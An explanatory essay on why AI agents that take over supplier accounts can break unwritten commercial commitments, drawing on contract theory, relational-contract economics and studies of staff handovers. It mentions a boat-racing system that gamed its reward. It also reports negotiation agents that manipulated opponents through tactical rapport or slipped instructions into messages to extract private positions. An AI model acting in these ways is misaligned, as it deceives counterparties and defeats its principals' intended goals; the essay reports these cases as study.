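# Can AI agents honor commitments that no document records?

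## What unwritten commitments are and why organizations rely on them

An unwritten commitment is something that one party to a relationship relies on the other to do, although no contract, email or database records it. Firms have always had such commitments, and the people who made them mostly just remembered them. AI agents now do some of those people's work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. The other side of the relationship, whether a supplier, a customer or an employee, is the counterparty. An agent learns about its principal's relationships from records and instructions, so it can break a commitment that appears in neither while doing exactly what its principal asked.

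Suppose a food maker buys its cartons from one supplier. Their contract gives the food maker 30 days to pay and lets the supplier charge £5,000 for each rush order. For eight years, the food maker's buyer has paid early every winter, when the supplier is short of cash, and the supplier has waived the charge on six rush orders a year. Now the buyer has retired, and an AI agent handles the payments with instructions to use the full 30 days, which saves the food maker £4,000 a year.

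The instruction is lawful and the contract supports it, but it puts £30,000 a year at risk, because the supplier has been waiving a £5,000 charge on each of six rush orders a year. Nothing in the food maker's files connects payment to rush orders. The contract covers them in separate clauses, and the accounts don't include charges that were never invoiced.

### Four things that look alike in a ledger

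The arrangement between the old buyer and the supplier is hard to classify. They may have agreed on the phone that the buyer would pay early in the winter and get free rush orders all year. If so, they made a spoken promise, which doesn't need to be written down to count as a promise. The contract scholar Ian Macneil (1979), in *Essays on the Nature of Contract*, quotes the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, which defines a promise as showing an intention to act in a specified way, so that the other party is justified in taking it as a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that all orthodox contracts contain promises, but many promises are not contracts, because the law also requires a bargain in which each side gives something in return for what it gets.

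Or perhaps neither of them ever mentioned it. One January the buyer paid early, in March the supplier waived a rush charge, and by the third winter each was planning around the other. The promise, if there is one, comes from their conduct. The Uniform Commercial Code, the American statute on sales of goods, allows for this. In the passage Macneil quotes, an agreement is the bargain the parties in fact have, which a court may find in their language or infer from the circumstances. These include their course of dealing, which is the pattern of their conduct in earlier transactions with each other.

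Unwritten commitments also include the customs of a trade. Suppose every carton maker in the district waives rush charges for regular customers. Then the waiver doesn't depend on the early payments, and it would have continued after the buyer retired. The agent could take its full 30 days to pay, and the food maker would lose nothing.

Last, the early payments may have been only a habit, a regular practice that nobody relies on and that can stop without breaking a commitment. Perhaps someone liked to clear their desk before Christmas. If the supplier never counted on the money, and waived the charges because it had spare capacity, the agent can stop paying early.

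All four stories produce the same payment dates and the same missing charges. They differ in whether anyone relies on the practice and what they think they are getting for it, and the ledger records neither.

The border between habit and commitment is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Macneil lists habit, alongside custom, status and kinship, among the things that let people count on future exchange when nobody has promised anything. A supplier can come to budget for a payment that began as tidiness. Macneil considers this normal in long relationships. The law of offer and acceptance treats commitment as either present or absent, but he argues that "no commitment in ongoing relations is ever quite a 100% commitment" and that anything one party does that affects the other carries at least a little commitment.

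### What businesspeople told Macaulay

The classic evidence that firms depend on such understandings comes from Stewart Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). Macaulay interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, for between 30 minutes and six hours each. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Seventeen made machinery, and none made food products, textiles, scientific instruments or petroleum products. Macaulay conceded that the error from sampling bias might be considerable, and he called the study preliminary.

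Even so, the buyers and sellers Macaulay asked about cancelled orders followed the same unwritten norm, which conflicted with contract law. Under that law, a buyer who orders 1,000 widgets and then changes its mind owes the seller's expenses so far plus the lost profit. All ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel orders freely, paying at most for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept this. One lawyer had learned to stop calling these cancellations breaches of contract because clients, who did not think they were doing anything wrong, objected.

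In disputes, too, firms with a detailed agreement about late delivery would often negotiate as if it did not exist. Only five of 12 purchasing agents had taken part in a contract dispute in which both sides had lawyers, and none had seen a case go through trial. A large manufacturer of packaging materials had checked its orders from a few days in each of four years. In 1953, 75% of them had produced either no agreement on terms or no binding contract, and in 1956 the share was still 59.5%. The firm printed each customer's design on the goods and could not salvage them if the customer backed out.

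According to Macaulay, people stayed honest mostly because of pressure from the people they dealt with. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have done business together for five to 25 years. Salesmen had to face angry customers, so they pressed their own factories to keep customers satisfied. Purchasing agents gossiped at trade meetings, and some big buyers sent suppliers report cards. Another of Macaulay's observations fits the carton case. A buyer that fears shortages has to build up goodwill with its suppliers beforehand, because the supplier decides who gets served in a shortage.

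Contracts were still useful. Most of the larger companies planned important deals carefully, and Macaulay noticed that legal rights could affect a negotiation even when nobody mentioned them, because demanding a right feels different from begging a favor. We cannot tell from his interviews what share of business relies on unwritten understandings. William Evan, a sociologist whose comment appeared with the article, asked how often businesses rely on them and under what conditions.

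Two details in the study matter more for an AI agent than its main finding does. The first is that departments disagreed about written terms. Sales staff disliked contracts, purchasing staff thought them a waste of time, and the treasurer, the controller and the auditor wanted more of them as a tool for running a large organization. An instruction to use the full 30 days is the kind a controller would give. In the carton example, it applies to a decision that a purchasing agent used to make using their own judgment.

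Macaulay also describes a scale of how far two parties have planned any given issue. At one end they have agreed on it explicitly, and at the other they have never thought about it. In between are tacit understandings that both share and unspoken assumptions that conflict. In his example, a buyer orders ten cars to use as taxis. Both sides may take it for granted that the buyer can cancel if the taxi trade collapses. But if a car turns out faulty, the seller may assume that a repair settles the matter while the buyer expects compensation for lost fares. An outsider can't tell the shared understanding from the hidden conflict, and neither can the parties until something goes wrong. The retired buyer may have thought of early payment as a courtesy that the supplier appreciated, while the supplier may have thought it was owed in return for the rush orders.

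### Why the terms stay off the page

In 1974 Macneil wrote that a promise made and a promise heard "are two different things", and concluded that promises, written or not, could never be a complete basis for dealing with the future. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) opened *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* with those lines, then collected the reasons economists and lawyers have found for leaving terms out of contracts, most of which apply to the cartons.

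- Nobody foresaw the situation. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop. When the food maker and its supplier signed, neither need have known that the supplier would run short every winter.
- Drafting costs time and goodwill. Macaulay's interviewees complained that arguing over remote contingencies held up sales and sometimes lost them.
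- A court could not check the facts. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, points out that courts in many cases lack the information to assess what the parties did. A clause that called for early payment "when the supplier is short of cash" would oblige a judge to decide how short is short.
- The parties wanted room to move. Some of Macaulay's businesspeople feared that under a careful contract they would get performance only to the letter, and would have to perform to the letter themselves. Economists describe a related choice, in which the parties leave a term open because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate. Some firms leave out far more than a term, as the retailer Marks and Spencer did when it chose to have no long-term contract with one of its clothing suppliers.

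A party may also deliberately keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal something it wants to hide. A supplier that asked for a clause on winter payments would disclose to its customer that it runs out of money in the winter, which could weaken its position in an upcoming price negotiation.

How much goes unsaid depends on the kind of deal. Macneil placed contracts along a spectrum. At one end are two strangers who agree at noon on the sale of a horse for $10 at sundown and expect never to see each other again. Almost everything that matters in their deal fits into a sentence. At the other end are marriages and family businesses, whose members never assume they can foresee everything and expect trouble along the way. The eight-year carton arrangement falls partway toward the family business. Some firms now write down the aims of such a relationship in what they call a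 formal relational contract, though the reasons above limit how much any document can cover.

### When keeping faith pays

Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when both sides keep it because they value the future of the relationship. Gibbons (2021), in *Deals That Start When You Sign Them*, adds that it is a shared understanding that depends too much on the details of one relationship for a court to enforce. Lawyers use the term more broadly, to include obligations that custom and conscience bring into a deal. Not every unwritten commitment is a relational contract, since a court might well enforce a spoken promise. But many are, and economic theory gives a simple test of when the parties will keep them.

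In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) set out the test with a small game. The first player decides whether to trust the second, who then decides whether to honor or betray that trust. If the second player honors it, each gets 1. If the second player betrays it, the second gets 2 and the first loses 1. If the first player doesn't trust, both get nothing. When the game is played only once, the second player does better by betraying, and the first, foreseeing this, doesn't trust. If they expect to play repeatedly, the first player can trust until the first betrayal and never afterward. Betrayal then gains the second player an extra 1 in that round but forfeits the 1 they could have earned in each later round.

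Let C be what the tempted party earns in a year of cooperation, D what it earns in the year it defects, and P what it earns in each year after that, under punishment, with D greater than C and C greater than P. Let r be the yearly discount rate, the interest rate at which the party marks down future money, raised to allow for the chance that the relationship ends anyway. One pound a year, starting next year, is then worth 1/r today. Cooperation is worth more than defection if

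(1 + 1/r) × C > D + (1/r) × P

which rearranges to

r < (C − P) / (D − C).

The numerator is what the party loses each year after the other side stops cooperating, and the denominator is its one-time gain from defecting.

The baseline for the food maker is a year in which it pays on day 30 and pays for every rush order. Compared with that, cooperating earns it £30,000 in waived charges less the £4,000 that early payment costs, so C = £26,000. If it starts to pay on day 30 and the supplier does not react until the end of the year, it keeps the waivers and saves the £4,000, so D = £30,000. After that the supplier charges for every rush order, and P = 0. The limit is 26,000 / 4,000 = 6.5, so early payment is better unless the food maker discounts the future at more than 650% a year. At an ordinary 10%, cooperation is worth £286,000 today and defection £30,000.

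The margin is so wide that the result holds even if the inputs are off by a good deal. A better outside option would change it. Suppose another carton maker would take the same rush orders for £1,000 each. The food maker could then fall out with its supplier and still be £24,000 a year better off than the baseline. P rises to £24,000 and the limit falls to 2,000 / 4,000, or 50%. Field evidence shows that firms respond to outside options. Gibbons and Henderson cite a study by John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff of firms in Vietnam in the mid-1990s, where suppliers gave buyers more time to pay if there were fewer similar suppliers within a kilometer. Buyers with fewer alternatives are more likely to pay what they owe. Gibbons and Henderson add that people in laboratory repeated games cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue.

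The agent, however, cannot do this calculation. Its records show the £4,000 saving, which is D − C, but not that the waived charges depend on the early payments. On the records alone, early payment costs £4,000 and brings no benefit. C looks like −£4,000 and D and P both look like zero, so no discount rate makes it worth paying even a day before the contract requires. An agent that optimized perfectly on those figures would choose wrongly every winter. If the supplier did start charging, a single rush order would cost more than the year's saving.

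The calculation also checks only whether the food maker has reason to keep its promise. The supplier has its own C, D and P, because it could take the early money and charge for rush orders anyway. Gibbons and Henderson suspect that such mutual dependence is more common. The supplier's figures depend on how badly it needs cash in January and what a rush order costs its factory, and the agent never sees the books that contain them.

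### Clarity and credibility

The inequality addresses only why anyone should believe a promise. Gibbons and Henderson call this the credibility problem, the difficulty of persuading the other side that one will keep one's word. They distinguish it from the clarity problem, the difficulty of making the other side understand what the promise is. As they acknowledge, the standard model leaves out the clarity problem by assuming that both parties know which actions count as cooperation, defection and punishment, and the payoff from each. They think this may be a "heroic assumption", especially early in a relationship.

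An unwritten understanding can fail in old relationships too. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, had for decades paid its Cleveland workers large yearly bonuses that no formula fixed and that both sides regarded as fair. Then the company expanded abroad and lost so much there that it made an overall loss, even though Cleveland's own earnings were at record levels. Until then, nobody had needed to know whether a fair bonus was a share of Cleveland's profit or of the whole firm's. Management based the bonus on Cleveland's profit and had to borrow to pay it.

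The same sort of gap ended badly at Credit Suisse, which had taken over the American investment bank First Boston. For two years it paid bonuses that were low by past standards but in line with those of competitors, who were also doing poorly. First Boston's bankers believed the rule was to match the market, while the Swiss believed it was to pay for performance. Because all the firms were performing alike, both rules produced the same bonuses, and nobody could have told from the payments which rule applied. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse based bonuses on that performance, and many prominent bankers left.

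The carton understanding could have a hidden gap of the same kind, because "pay early in the winter" and "pay early when the supplier is short of cash" have so far led to the same payments.

According to Gibbons and Henderson, a party needs two kinds of knowledge before it can take part in a relational contract. Task knowledge is knowing what counts as cooperation on its own side. Relational knowledge is knowing what the other party could do in reply, what the other party would gain from each choice, and what it stands to lose itself if cooperation ends. A newcomer has to infer much of this, because defection and punishment don't occur while the relationship is healthy. Gibbons remarks that even people who share a deep understanding after long experience may find it hard to explain to someone new. An AI agent that takes over a supplier account is also a newcomer, even if it remembers documents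 very well.

Clarity and credibility also interfere with each other. If one side does something unexpected, the other has to decide whether it was a misunderstanding or a trick. The first winter that the food maker pays on day 30, the supplier cannot tell whether the firm forgot the arrangement, never knew of it, or decided to take advantage. Each possibility calls for a different response. Starting to charge feels safest to a supplier short of cash, but it also does the most to end the relationship.

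### An AI's objective as an incomplete contract

Everything so far would apply to a new human buyer, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, argue that contract theory also describes a problem in designing AI. A learning system has a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. Designers intend it to capture what they want, but it never fully does, for reasons similar to those that leave contracts incomplete. Designers cannot think of every case, more careful engineering costs money, they don't know how to specify some goals, and they put off specifying others until they have learned more. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points scored in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score well by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such failures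 routine and largely unavoidable, and they think designers should plan for them as lawyers plan for gaps in contracts.

An agent built on a language model typically gets its orders in words, which makes the comparison even closer. The instruction "Use the full 30 days" is a term in an incomplete agreement between the food maker and its agent. It doesn't specify what to do if a supplier has come to depend on a different arrangement.

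Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's central example comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It was trained in an empty room, and its reward function doesn't account for vases, so when a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. A person paid per box, with no instructions about vases, would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the implied terms that courts, customs and other people add to the worker's written contract. The worker can work out that breaking the vase would count as a wrong and would bring some penalty, such as a pay deduction, dismissal, a bad reputation or shame.

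Adding vases to the reward function would not solve the problem, because the right way to treat the vase depends on the circumstances. Perhaps the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and nobody cares about a vase. Or perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. A list of norms long enough to cover such cases would be another complete contract, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider just as impossible to write. They also reject a general instruction to disturb as little as possible, because it gives the wrong answer when trauma patients need the equipment. They conjecture that any robust solution must draw on norms from outside the objective. The system would have to learn to predict how its community would judge an act, and count likely condemnation as a loss.

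Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that the comparison is strained in one respect, because human agents have interests of their own, while an AI system in principle has only the goal that its designer gave it. Those interests are why economists worry about giving people incentives, and also why social sanctions work on people: a worker can lose a job, a reputation or a friend. They reply that once the stated goal differs from the intended one, the system and the human are in effect pursuing different ends, so the problem of conflicting interests returns. Their answer on sanctions is weaker. Penalties that a community imposes from outside "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context", they write, and they fall back on designing in an equivalent of guilt. This is a real loss for the carton supplier, who could rely on the old buyer's word partly because the buyer would have had to take the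 supplier's phone call if he broke it.

The vase example is also too easy in one way, because the norm against breaking vases belongs to a whole community, and a stranger could apply it. But two people worked out between them that this food maker would pay this supplier early in the winter, so even an agent that understood commercial custom perfectly could not learn of the arrangement from custom alone. The agent might learn from custom that a decent firm finds out whether anyone depends on an eight-year practice before ending it, but it would have to get the particulars from the supplier or the man who retired.

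## What is lost when someone who does not know the understanding takes over

The £30,000 a year that the food maker stands to lose is an invented figure. Real figures have to come from human handovers, which economists have studied for decades, because AI agents have only recently begun to take over supplier accounts. None of the studies isolates an arrangement quite like the one over the cartons, but they give a rough idea of how large the losses can be and a better idea of what makes them larger or smaller.

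### Borrowers whose loan officer left

The closest match is *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014), which uses monthly records from 2006 to 2008 on 187,000 clients and 480 loan officers at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. The loans had no real collateral, so the bank relied heavily on its officers, who visited each business and judged how much it could repay. Officers never formally recorded many of the facts behind those judgments. New clients went to whichever officer in the branch was free and usually stayed with that person.

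Drexler and Schoar compared each client's borrowing while their loan officer was away with their borrowing at other times. In an ordinary month, 5.98% of clients got a new loan, and this fell by 1.18 percentage points, or about a fifth, when the officer was away. Clients applied less often, and replacement officers turned down more of those who did apply. Clients who had been up to date also became about a fifth more likely to miss a payment. Interest rates and the length of loans did not change. Only 11% of the clients whom a replacement rejected borrowed elsewhere.

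The effects varied with the reason for the absence. The table shows them as changes in percentage points. The monthly averages were 5.98% for a new loan from the bank, 16.92% for a loan from another lender and 4.04% for a missed payment.

| Why the officer left | Officers | New loan from the bank | Loan from another lender | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness | 32 | −1.19 | +2.15 | +0.95 |
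| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | no clear change | +0.76 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | no clear change | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 (borderline) | no clear change | +1.16 |

Loan officers who fell seriously ill had no chance to brief anyone. Some of their clients got loans from other lenders, which suggests that they were decent risks but the replacement didn't know how to assess them. Officers going on maternity leave had months to prepare. In the month before they left, their clients applied for more loans than usual and borrowed less elsewhere. Drexler and Schoar suspect that these officers arranged credit for their clients before leaving because they doubted that a replacement could learn enough in time.

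Lending fell most when officers were dismissed, but part of that fall was probably healthy. Defaults also rose sharply, and the dismissed officers seem to have been renewing loans to failing clients to hide their own mistakes.

Resignations did the least harm to lending. Most of those who resigned had offers from other banks, gave a few weeks' notice and wanted to keep a good name in a small industry. Drexler and Schoar conclude that a handover does less harm when the person leaving has both the time and a reason to pass on what they know. This is plausible, but the study covers only 15 resignations. Lending fell more than half as much after a resignation as after a sick leave, and the margins of error are too wide to tell the two apart. Missed payments rose most after resignations, although defaults did not. Perhaps a successor can learn from a good briefing which clients are reliable, but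 the clients don't come to feel that they owe the successor anything.

After a sick leave, clients with small loans lost more than twice as much access to credit as clients with large ones, and clients with low credit scores did worse than those with high scores. Replacements relied on the file, so the clients with the weakest files suffered most. But the length of the relationship made no difference, which surprised Drexler and Schoar. A firm that uses years of dealing to estimate what it would lose with each supplier may therefore be protecting the wrong ones.

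Replacements for loan officers who were sick or on maternity leave also gave fewer new loans to clients who were slightly behind on their payments, probably because they couldn't tell a client who was briefly short of cash from one who was failing. A newcomer would have much the same trouble judging a carton maker that runs short every winter. In a later study of Brazilian banks, *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) similarly found that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information and raises their risk, especially when loan officers leave.

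The food maker had notice that its buyer was retiring, as BancoEstado did when an officer resigned. But an agent that inherits only the buyer's files starts in roughly the same position as the replacement for an officer who fell sick.

### Two private languages

When a loan officer leaves, knowledge that one person had is lost. Two groups can also do worse when they are brought together, even if each has an understanding that works well. Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), reproduced this in a laboratory with students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. Each pair of students formed a "firm" and shared a set of 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, described eight of the photographs so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

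At first this took 249 seconds on average, but by round 20 it took 48. One pair began with a long description of three people, two computers and a woman with short blond hair, and after several rounds just said "PowerPoint". Another called a photograph "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like their professor.

Weber and Camerer then merged the firms two at a time. A manager from one firm now described the photographs to both their old partner and a newcomer from the other firm. The average time jumped to 130 seconds, rising in all 11 sessions. Even the old partner slowed down, because the manager had to keep going back over things for the newcomer. Five control groups that had started with three members were as fast as the pairs, so the extra person did not cause the slowdown. Over the last five of the ten rounds after the merger, the average was 61 seconds, still slower than the 52 seconds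 the separate firms had averaged just before it.

The students also underestimated how much the merger would slow them down. Before it, they had seen both firms' full records and could earn money for an accurate forecast. They predicted an average of 69 seconds for the ten rounds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 forecasts were too optimistic. Afterwards, the newcomers rated their new manager's competence at 4.8 out of 9, against 6.7 for their old partner. Members of the acquiring firm admitted that the newcomer had the harder job, but the manager's original partner still rated the newcomer as less competent than the manager.

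Naming photographs is very different from running a supplier account, and Weber and Camerer call their version of culture minimal. If anything, the students had an easier task, because they wanted the same thing, knew within seconds when a description had failed, and could complain. One newcomer snapped, "Stop telling me what they're wearing". A carton supplier paid on day 30 may not complain, and may simply conclude that the food maker has become a worse customer.

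### Successors who never made the promise

The successors discussed so far meant well, but others gain from not being bound by an understanding. In the 1980s investors bought many American companies against the wishes of their managers, usually paying well above the market price for the shares. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that some of that premium came from breaking promises, whereas many economists took it as a measure of how much better the new owners would run the business.

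They argue that a company benefits when people trust its promises. A supplier will buy special equipment for one customer only if it trusts that customer not to take advantage of it afterwards, and young workers will accept low pay if they trust the firm to make up for it later. Shareholders therefore benefit from appointing managers who keep their word even when breaking it would be profitable. When some of those promises later become expensive, the existing managers won't break them, but a buyer who replaces the managers can. The shareholders who sell to that buyer get a share of the savings.

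Even small promises can matter. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm that is worth $100, earns $10 a year and pays $70 a year in wages. Overpaying its workers by 5% costs the firm $3.50 a year, which takes 35% off its value.

Their main case is Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. They estimate that Icahn paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million. Afterwards the pilots took a pay cut of about 30%, the machinists took a cut of 15%, and lower-paid recruits replaced many flight attendants. By their count, this moved at least $200 million a year from workers to the company. At a discount rate of 25%, the transfer was worth $800 million. Subtracting the shares and profit-sharing that workers got in return leaves $600 million, about one and a half times the premium.

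TWA is an awkward example, though, as Shleifer and Summers admit. Wages there had been set under government regulation, and the old managers were on bad terms with the workers, so they were hardly protecting a relationship of trust. In a comment printed with the chapter, the economist Oliver Williamson suggested instead that managers in protected industries had paid generous wages to avoid trouble, which could not last once competition arrived. Bengt Holmstrom, in a second comment, asked why shareholders would need a raider if they could appoint and replace managers themselves.

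Later tests found some broken promises, but not enough to explain most of the gains from takeovers. Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach (1990), in *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers*, looked at whether buyers took surplus money out of the pension fund, money that employees might have expected to receive as higher pensions. Across 413 takeovers, buyers did so within two years in 15.1% of hostile deals and 8.4% of friendly ones. In those cases, the money explained about 11% of the takeover premium on average, and Pontiff and colleagues concluded that this was too little to be the main source of gains. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) gave more weight to the consolidation of industries, with layoffs as a possible contributor.

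*Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?* (Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark, 1995) found little evidence that raiders targeted firms that paid workers more than their current output justified, as they should have if they were looking for promises to break. But after the takeovers, firms employed fewer senior workers, and in firms with older workforces pay rose less steeply with seniority. So the people who had waited longest for their reward tended to lose it, even if nobody bought the company for that purpose.

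The best evidence on suppliers comes from leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers pay mostly with borrowed money. *Financial leverage and bargaining power with suppliers* (Brown, Fee and Thomas, 2009) found that the share prices of a firm's suppliers fell when the firm announced such a buyout. Suppliers that had probably invested heavily in that one relationship did worse than sellers of commodities, and their profit margins also shrank.

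Holmstrom pointed out that a raider need not lose reputation by breaking a promise, because "he never made any promise". An AI agent isn't after anyone's pension, but it never promised the carton maker anything either, and the instruction that does the damage can look like ordinary good management.

### Why General Motors could not copy what it could see

A successor may not be able to avoid these losses even by studying the arrangement carefully, as the history of General Motors suggests. GM's share of the American car market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when it went bankrupt. Part of its trouble was that Toyota had close, informal working relationships with its suppliers and workers, and GM did not manage to build them.

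GM had ample information about Toyota's methods. Scholars and journalists described them at length, and from 1984 the two companies jointly ran a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier after years of bad labor relations. Almost all the assembly workers had worked there under GM, and Toyota took back the entire union leadership. The plant went on to match Toyota's Japanese factories in productivity and quality. Yet GM as a whole changed very slowly. It was used to treating suppliers and factory workers as interchangeable and to basing decisions on well-defined financial criteria.

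Among American parts makers that sold to both Toyota and American carmakers, the average firm halved its defects for Toyota between 1990 and 1996. It cut defects for its largest American customer by 26% over the same period.

Poor relationships with suppliers explain only part of GM's decline. Many people blame its union contracts, and its labor cost about $73 an hour, against $48 at its Japanese competitors, largely because of pensions and health care for retired workers. But those costs came to around $1,600 a car in 2005, while in 2000 GM's cars were selling for $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas. The costs per car were also high partly because GM was selling fewer cars. GM's leaders also spent much of the 1970s and 1980s denying or misreading the Japanese threat. Nobody knows how much of the 26-point loss of market share came from poor relationships with suppliers. For someone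 deploying an agent, the more useful lesson is that GM had full access to a description of how another firm cooperates and still could not cooperate in the same way.

### AI agents are already at the table

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate more supplier deals than a human team could handle, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, a July 2026 trade-press report from PYMNTS. The resulting contracts are binding. Agents also process purchase orders, and PYMNTS adds that companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

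The same report describes a competition, led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro at MIT Sloan, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent built only to win. But some of the warmth was tactical, which makes the result less reassuring for suppliers. One successful agent, called "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport first and then use what it learned to claim more value. Another did well by slipping instructions into its messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing their private positions.

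The competition measured how satisfied the other side was, but the other side was software, so we can't tell from the scores whether a human supplier would still take a rush order next March. To measure the effect on relationships, a company would need records like BancoEstado's, which follow the same counterparties before and after their contact changes and compare them with others whose contact stayed.

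*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller whose agent sets prices and a buyer whose agent decides whether to accept them. Each agent makes its own estimate of what the goods are worth. The buyer's agent must keep a fixed share of its estimate for its principal, which caps the price it will accept. The agents can fail to trade even if both principals believe in the same split. If both want the buyer to keep 20% of the value, but the seller's agent thinks the goods are worth more than the buyer's agent does, the price the seller's agent considers fair will be above the buyer's cap.

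An offer over the cap also harms the relationship, provided that the buyer can tell who made it. Xie tracks the harm with a number called relationship distance, r, which is 1 when all is well. The seller's profit from each sale is divided by r, to stand for lost sales and extra friction. After an attributable offer at price p to a buyer whose cap is c, the next period's distance is

r′ = 1 + ρ(r − 1) + γ × (the amount by which p exceeds c),

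up to some maximum. Here ρ is the share of old damage that persists from one period to the next, and γ is how much damage each pound of excess does.

Suppose the supplier in the carton example starts using a pricing agent. The food maker's agent values a bundle of cartons at £2.50 and must keep 20% of that, so its cap is £2.00. The pricing agent asks for £2.40, which is £0.40 above the cap. With two of the values Xie uses in simulations, ρ = 0.78 and γ = 1.5, distance rises from 1 to 1 + 1.5 × 0.40 = 1.6. In the next period, the supplier earns only 62.5% of what it would otherwise have made on the same sale. Three periods after that, if there are no more bad offers, distance is still about 1.28 and the supplier earns 78%.

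The food maker's agent would have rejected £2.40, but in Xie's model the offer still does damage because it reveals that the seller was willing to try. A seller will therefore stay below the cap if it cares enough about future sales, but not if it looks only at today's margin or can shed its identity and start again under another name. Better data about the customer doesn't help by itself, because it can make overcharging more precise without making the seller more restrained.

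Xie assumes this damage and has no data on agents to confirm it. The closest support is a field experiment Xie cites, by Anderson and Simester (2010), on human customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, including orders for other kinds of goods, and the firm's most valuable customers reacted most strongly. Suppliers can probably be antagonized too. But the agent's problem is harder than the one in Xie's model, where the buyer's cap is a definite number that a computer system could check an offer against. No system records the carton supplier's expectation of being paid early. The model also assumes that old damage fades at a steady rate, whereas a supplier who feels cheated may leave.

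### When the successor is software

A human buyer takes over a few dozen accounts, but an agent can take over all of a firm's accounts on the same day. Suppose the food maker has 300 suppliers, and the agent saves £4,000 a year on each by paying on day 30, for a total of £1.2 million. Suppose 30 of those suppliers have arrangements like the carton maker's, each worth £30,000 a year. The food maker loses £900,000 of favors but still ends up £300,000 ahead, so whoever reviews the agent will probably call it a success. If the agent had kept paying those 30 suppliers early, the firm would have been £1.08 million ahead. With these figures, paying everyone on day 30 looks profitable as long as fewer than about 13% of suppliers have such an arrangement.

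Moving every supplier to the agent at once also makes the damage hard to detect, because no suppliers are left to compare them with. Drexler and Schoar could measure what BancoEstado lost only because most clients still had their usual officer. Without such a comparison, a general rise in rush charges could be mistaken for inflation or a bad year in the carton trade.

A new human buyer also picks things up without looking for them. Someone from accounts mentions in the corridor that they always pay the carton supplier before Christmas, or a driver grumbles about it at the loading bay. Little of this reaches an agent, because people rarely email each other about things everyone around them already knows. The agent could ask about such arrangements, but a person in the building often hears about them before knowing to ask.

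An agent may also follow written terms more strictly than people do. Macaulay found that people often set such terms aside. Buyers may have quietly made exceptions to a payment policy for years for suppliers they needed, and the policy may have been tolerable only because of those exceptions. If an agent applied the policy to every invoice, the food maker's arrangement with the carton supplier would end without anyone deciding to end it or changing a document. The same strictness could help the supplier if someone told the agent about the arrangement, since the agent could then pay early every winter, including those when a busy buyer would have forgotten.

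## Finding signs of a commitment the documents do not state

Nobody will tell the agent about the carton arrangement unless they realize it doesn't know. So it first needs a reason to suspect that an arrangement exists. It has the contract, eight years of payments and orders, and perhaps the old buyer's email. An unstated arrangement can still affect what these records contain, but so can habits, mistakes and the time of year.

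### Traces and their innocent explanations

The easiest sign to find is conduct that repeatedly departs from the contract in the other side's favor. The food maker had 30 days to pay, and every winter it paid sooner. An agent can compare each payment with its due date and rank suppliers by the gap. But there may be an ordinary reason for the gap. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (2025), written for analysts who compare a firm's logged work with its official procedures, gives a sensible order for checking. The analyst first rules out bad data, then asks whether the official procedure is out of date or describes some other process, and only then considers whether circumstances justified the exception. The food maker may pay its carton supplier early because its accounts department clears every invoice when it closes its books before Christmas. Or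 someone may have signed an amendment that cut the term to ten days and filed it elsewhere, in which case a document does require the early payment.

Unused rights are harder to spot because they leave no entry. Over eight years the food maker placed 48 rush orders and never paid the rush charge, so £240,000 is missing from accounts that look normal. To notice, the agent has to work out what each clause of the contract should have produced and check whether it's there. Even then, the missing charges don't show whether a sales director waived them as a favor or a billing clerk never read the rush-order clause. People act on false beliefs and biases, so a few observed actions often fit several different sets of preferences (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015).

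A cost with no stated reason can also be a sign of a commitment. Suppose the food maker also pays £150 a month for a corner of a warehouse that holds the supplier's spare pallets. The old buyer may have offered the space after a flood at the supplier's factory, or the payment may have continued after it was no longer needed. An agent told to cut waste will probably find commitments of this kind early and cancel them.

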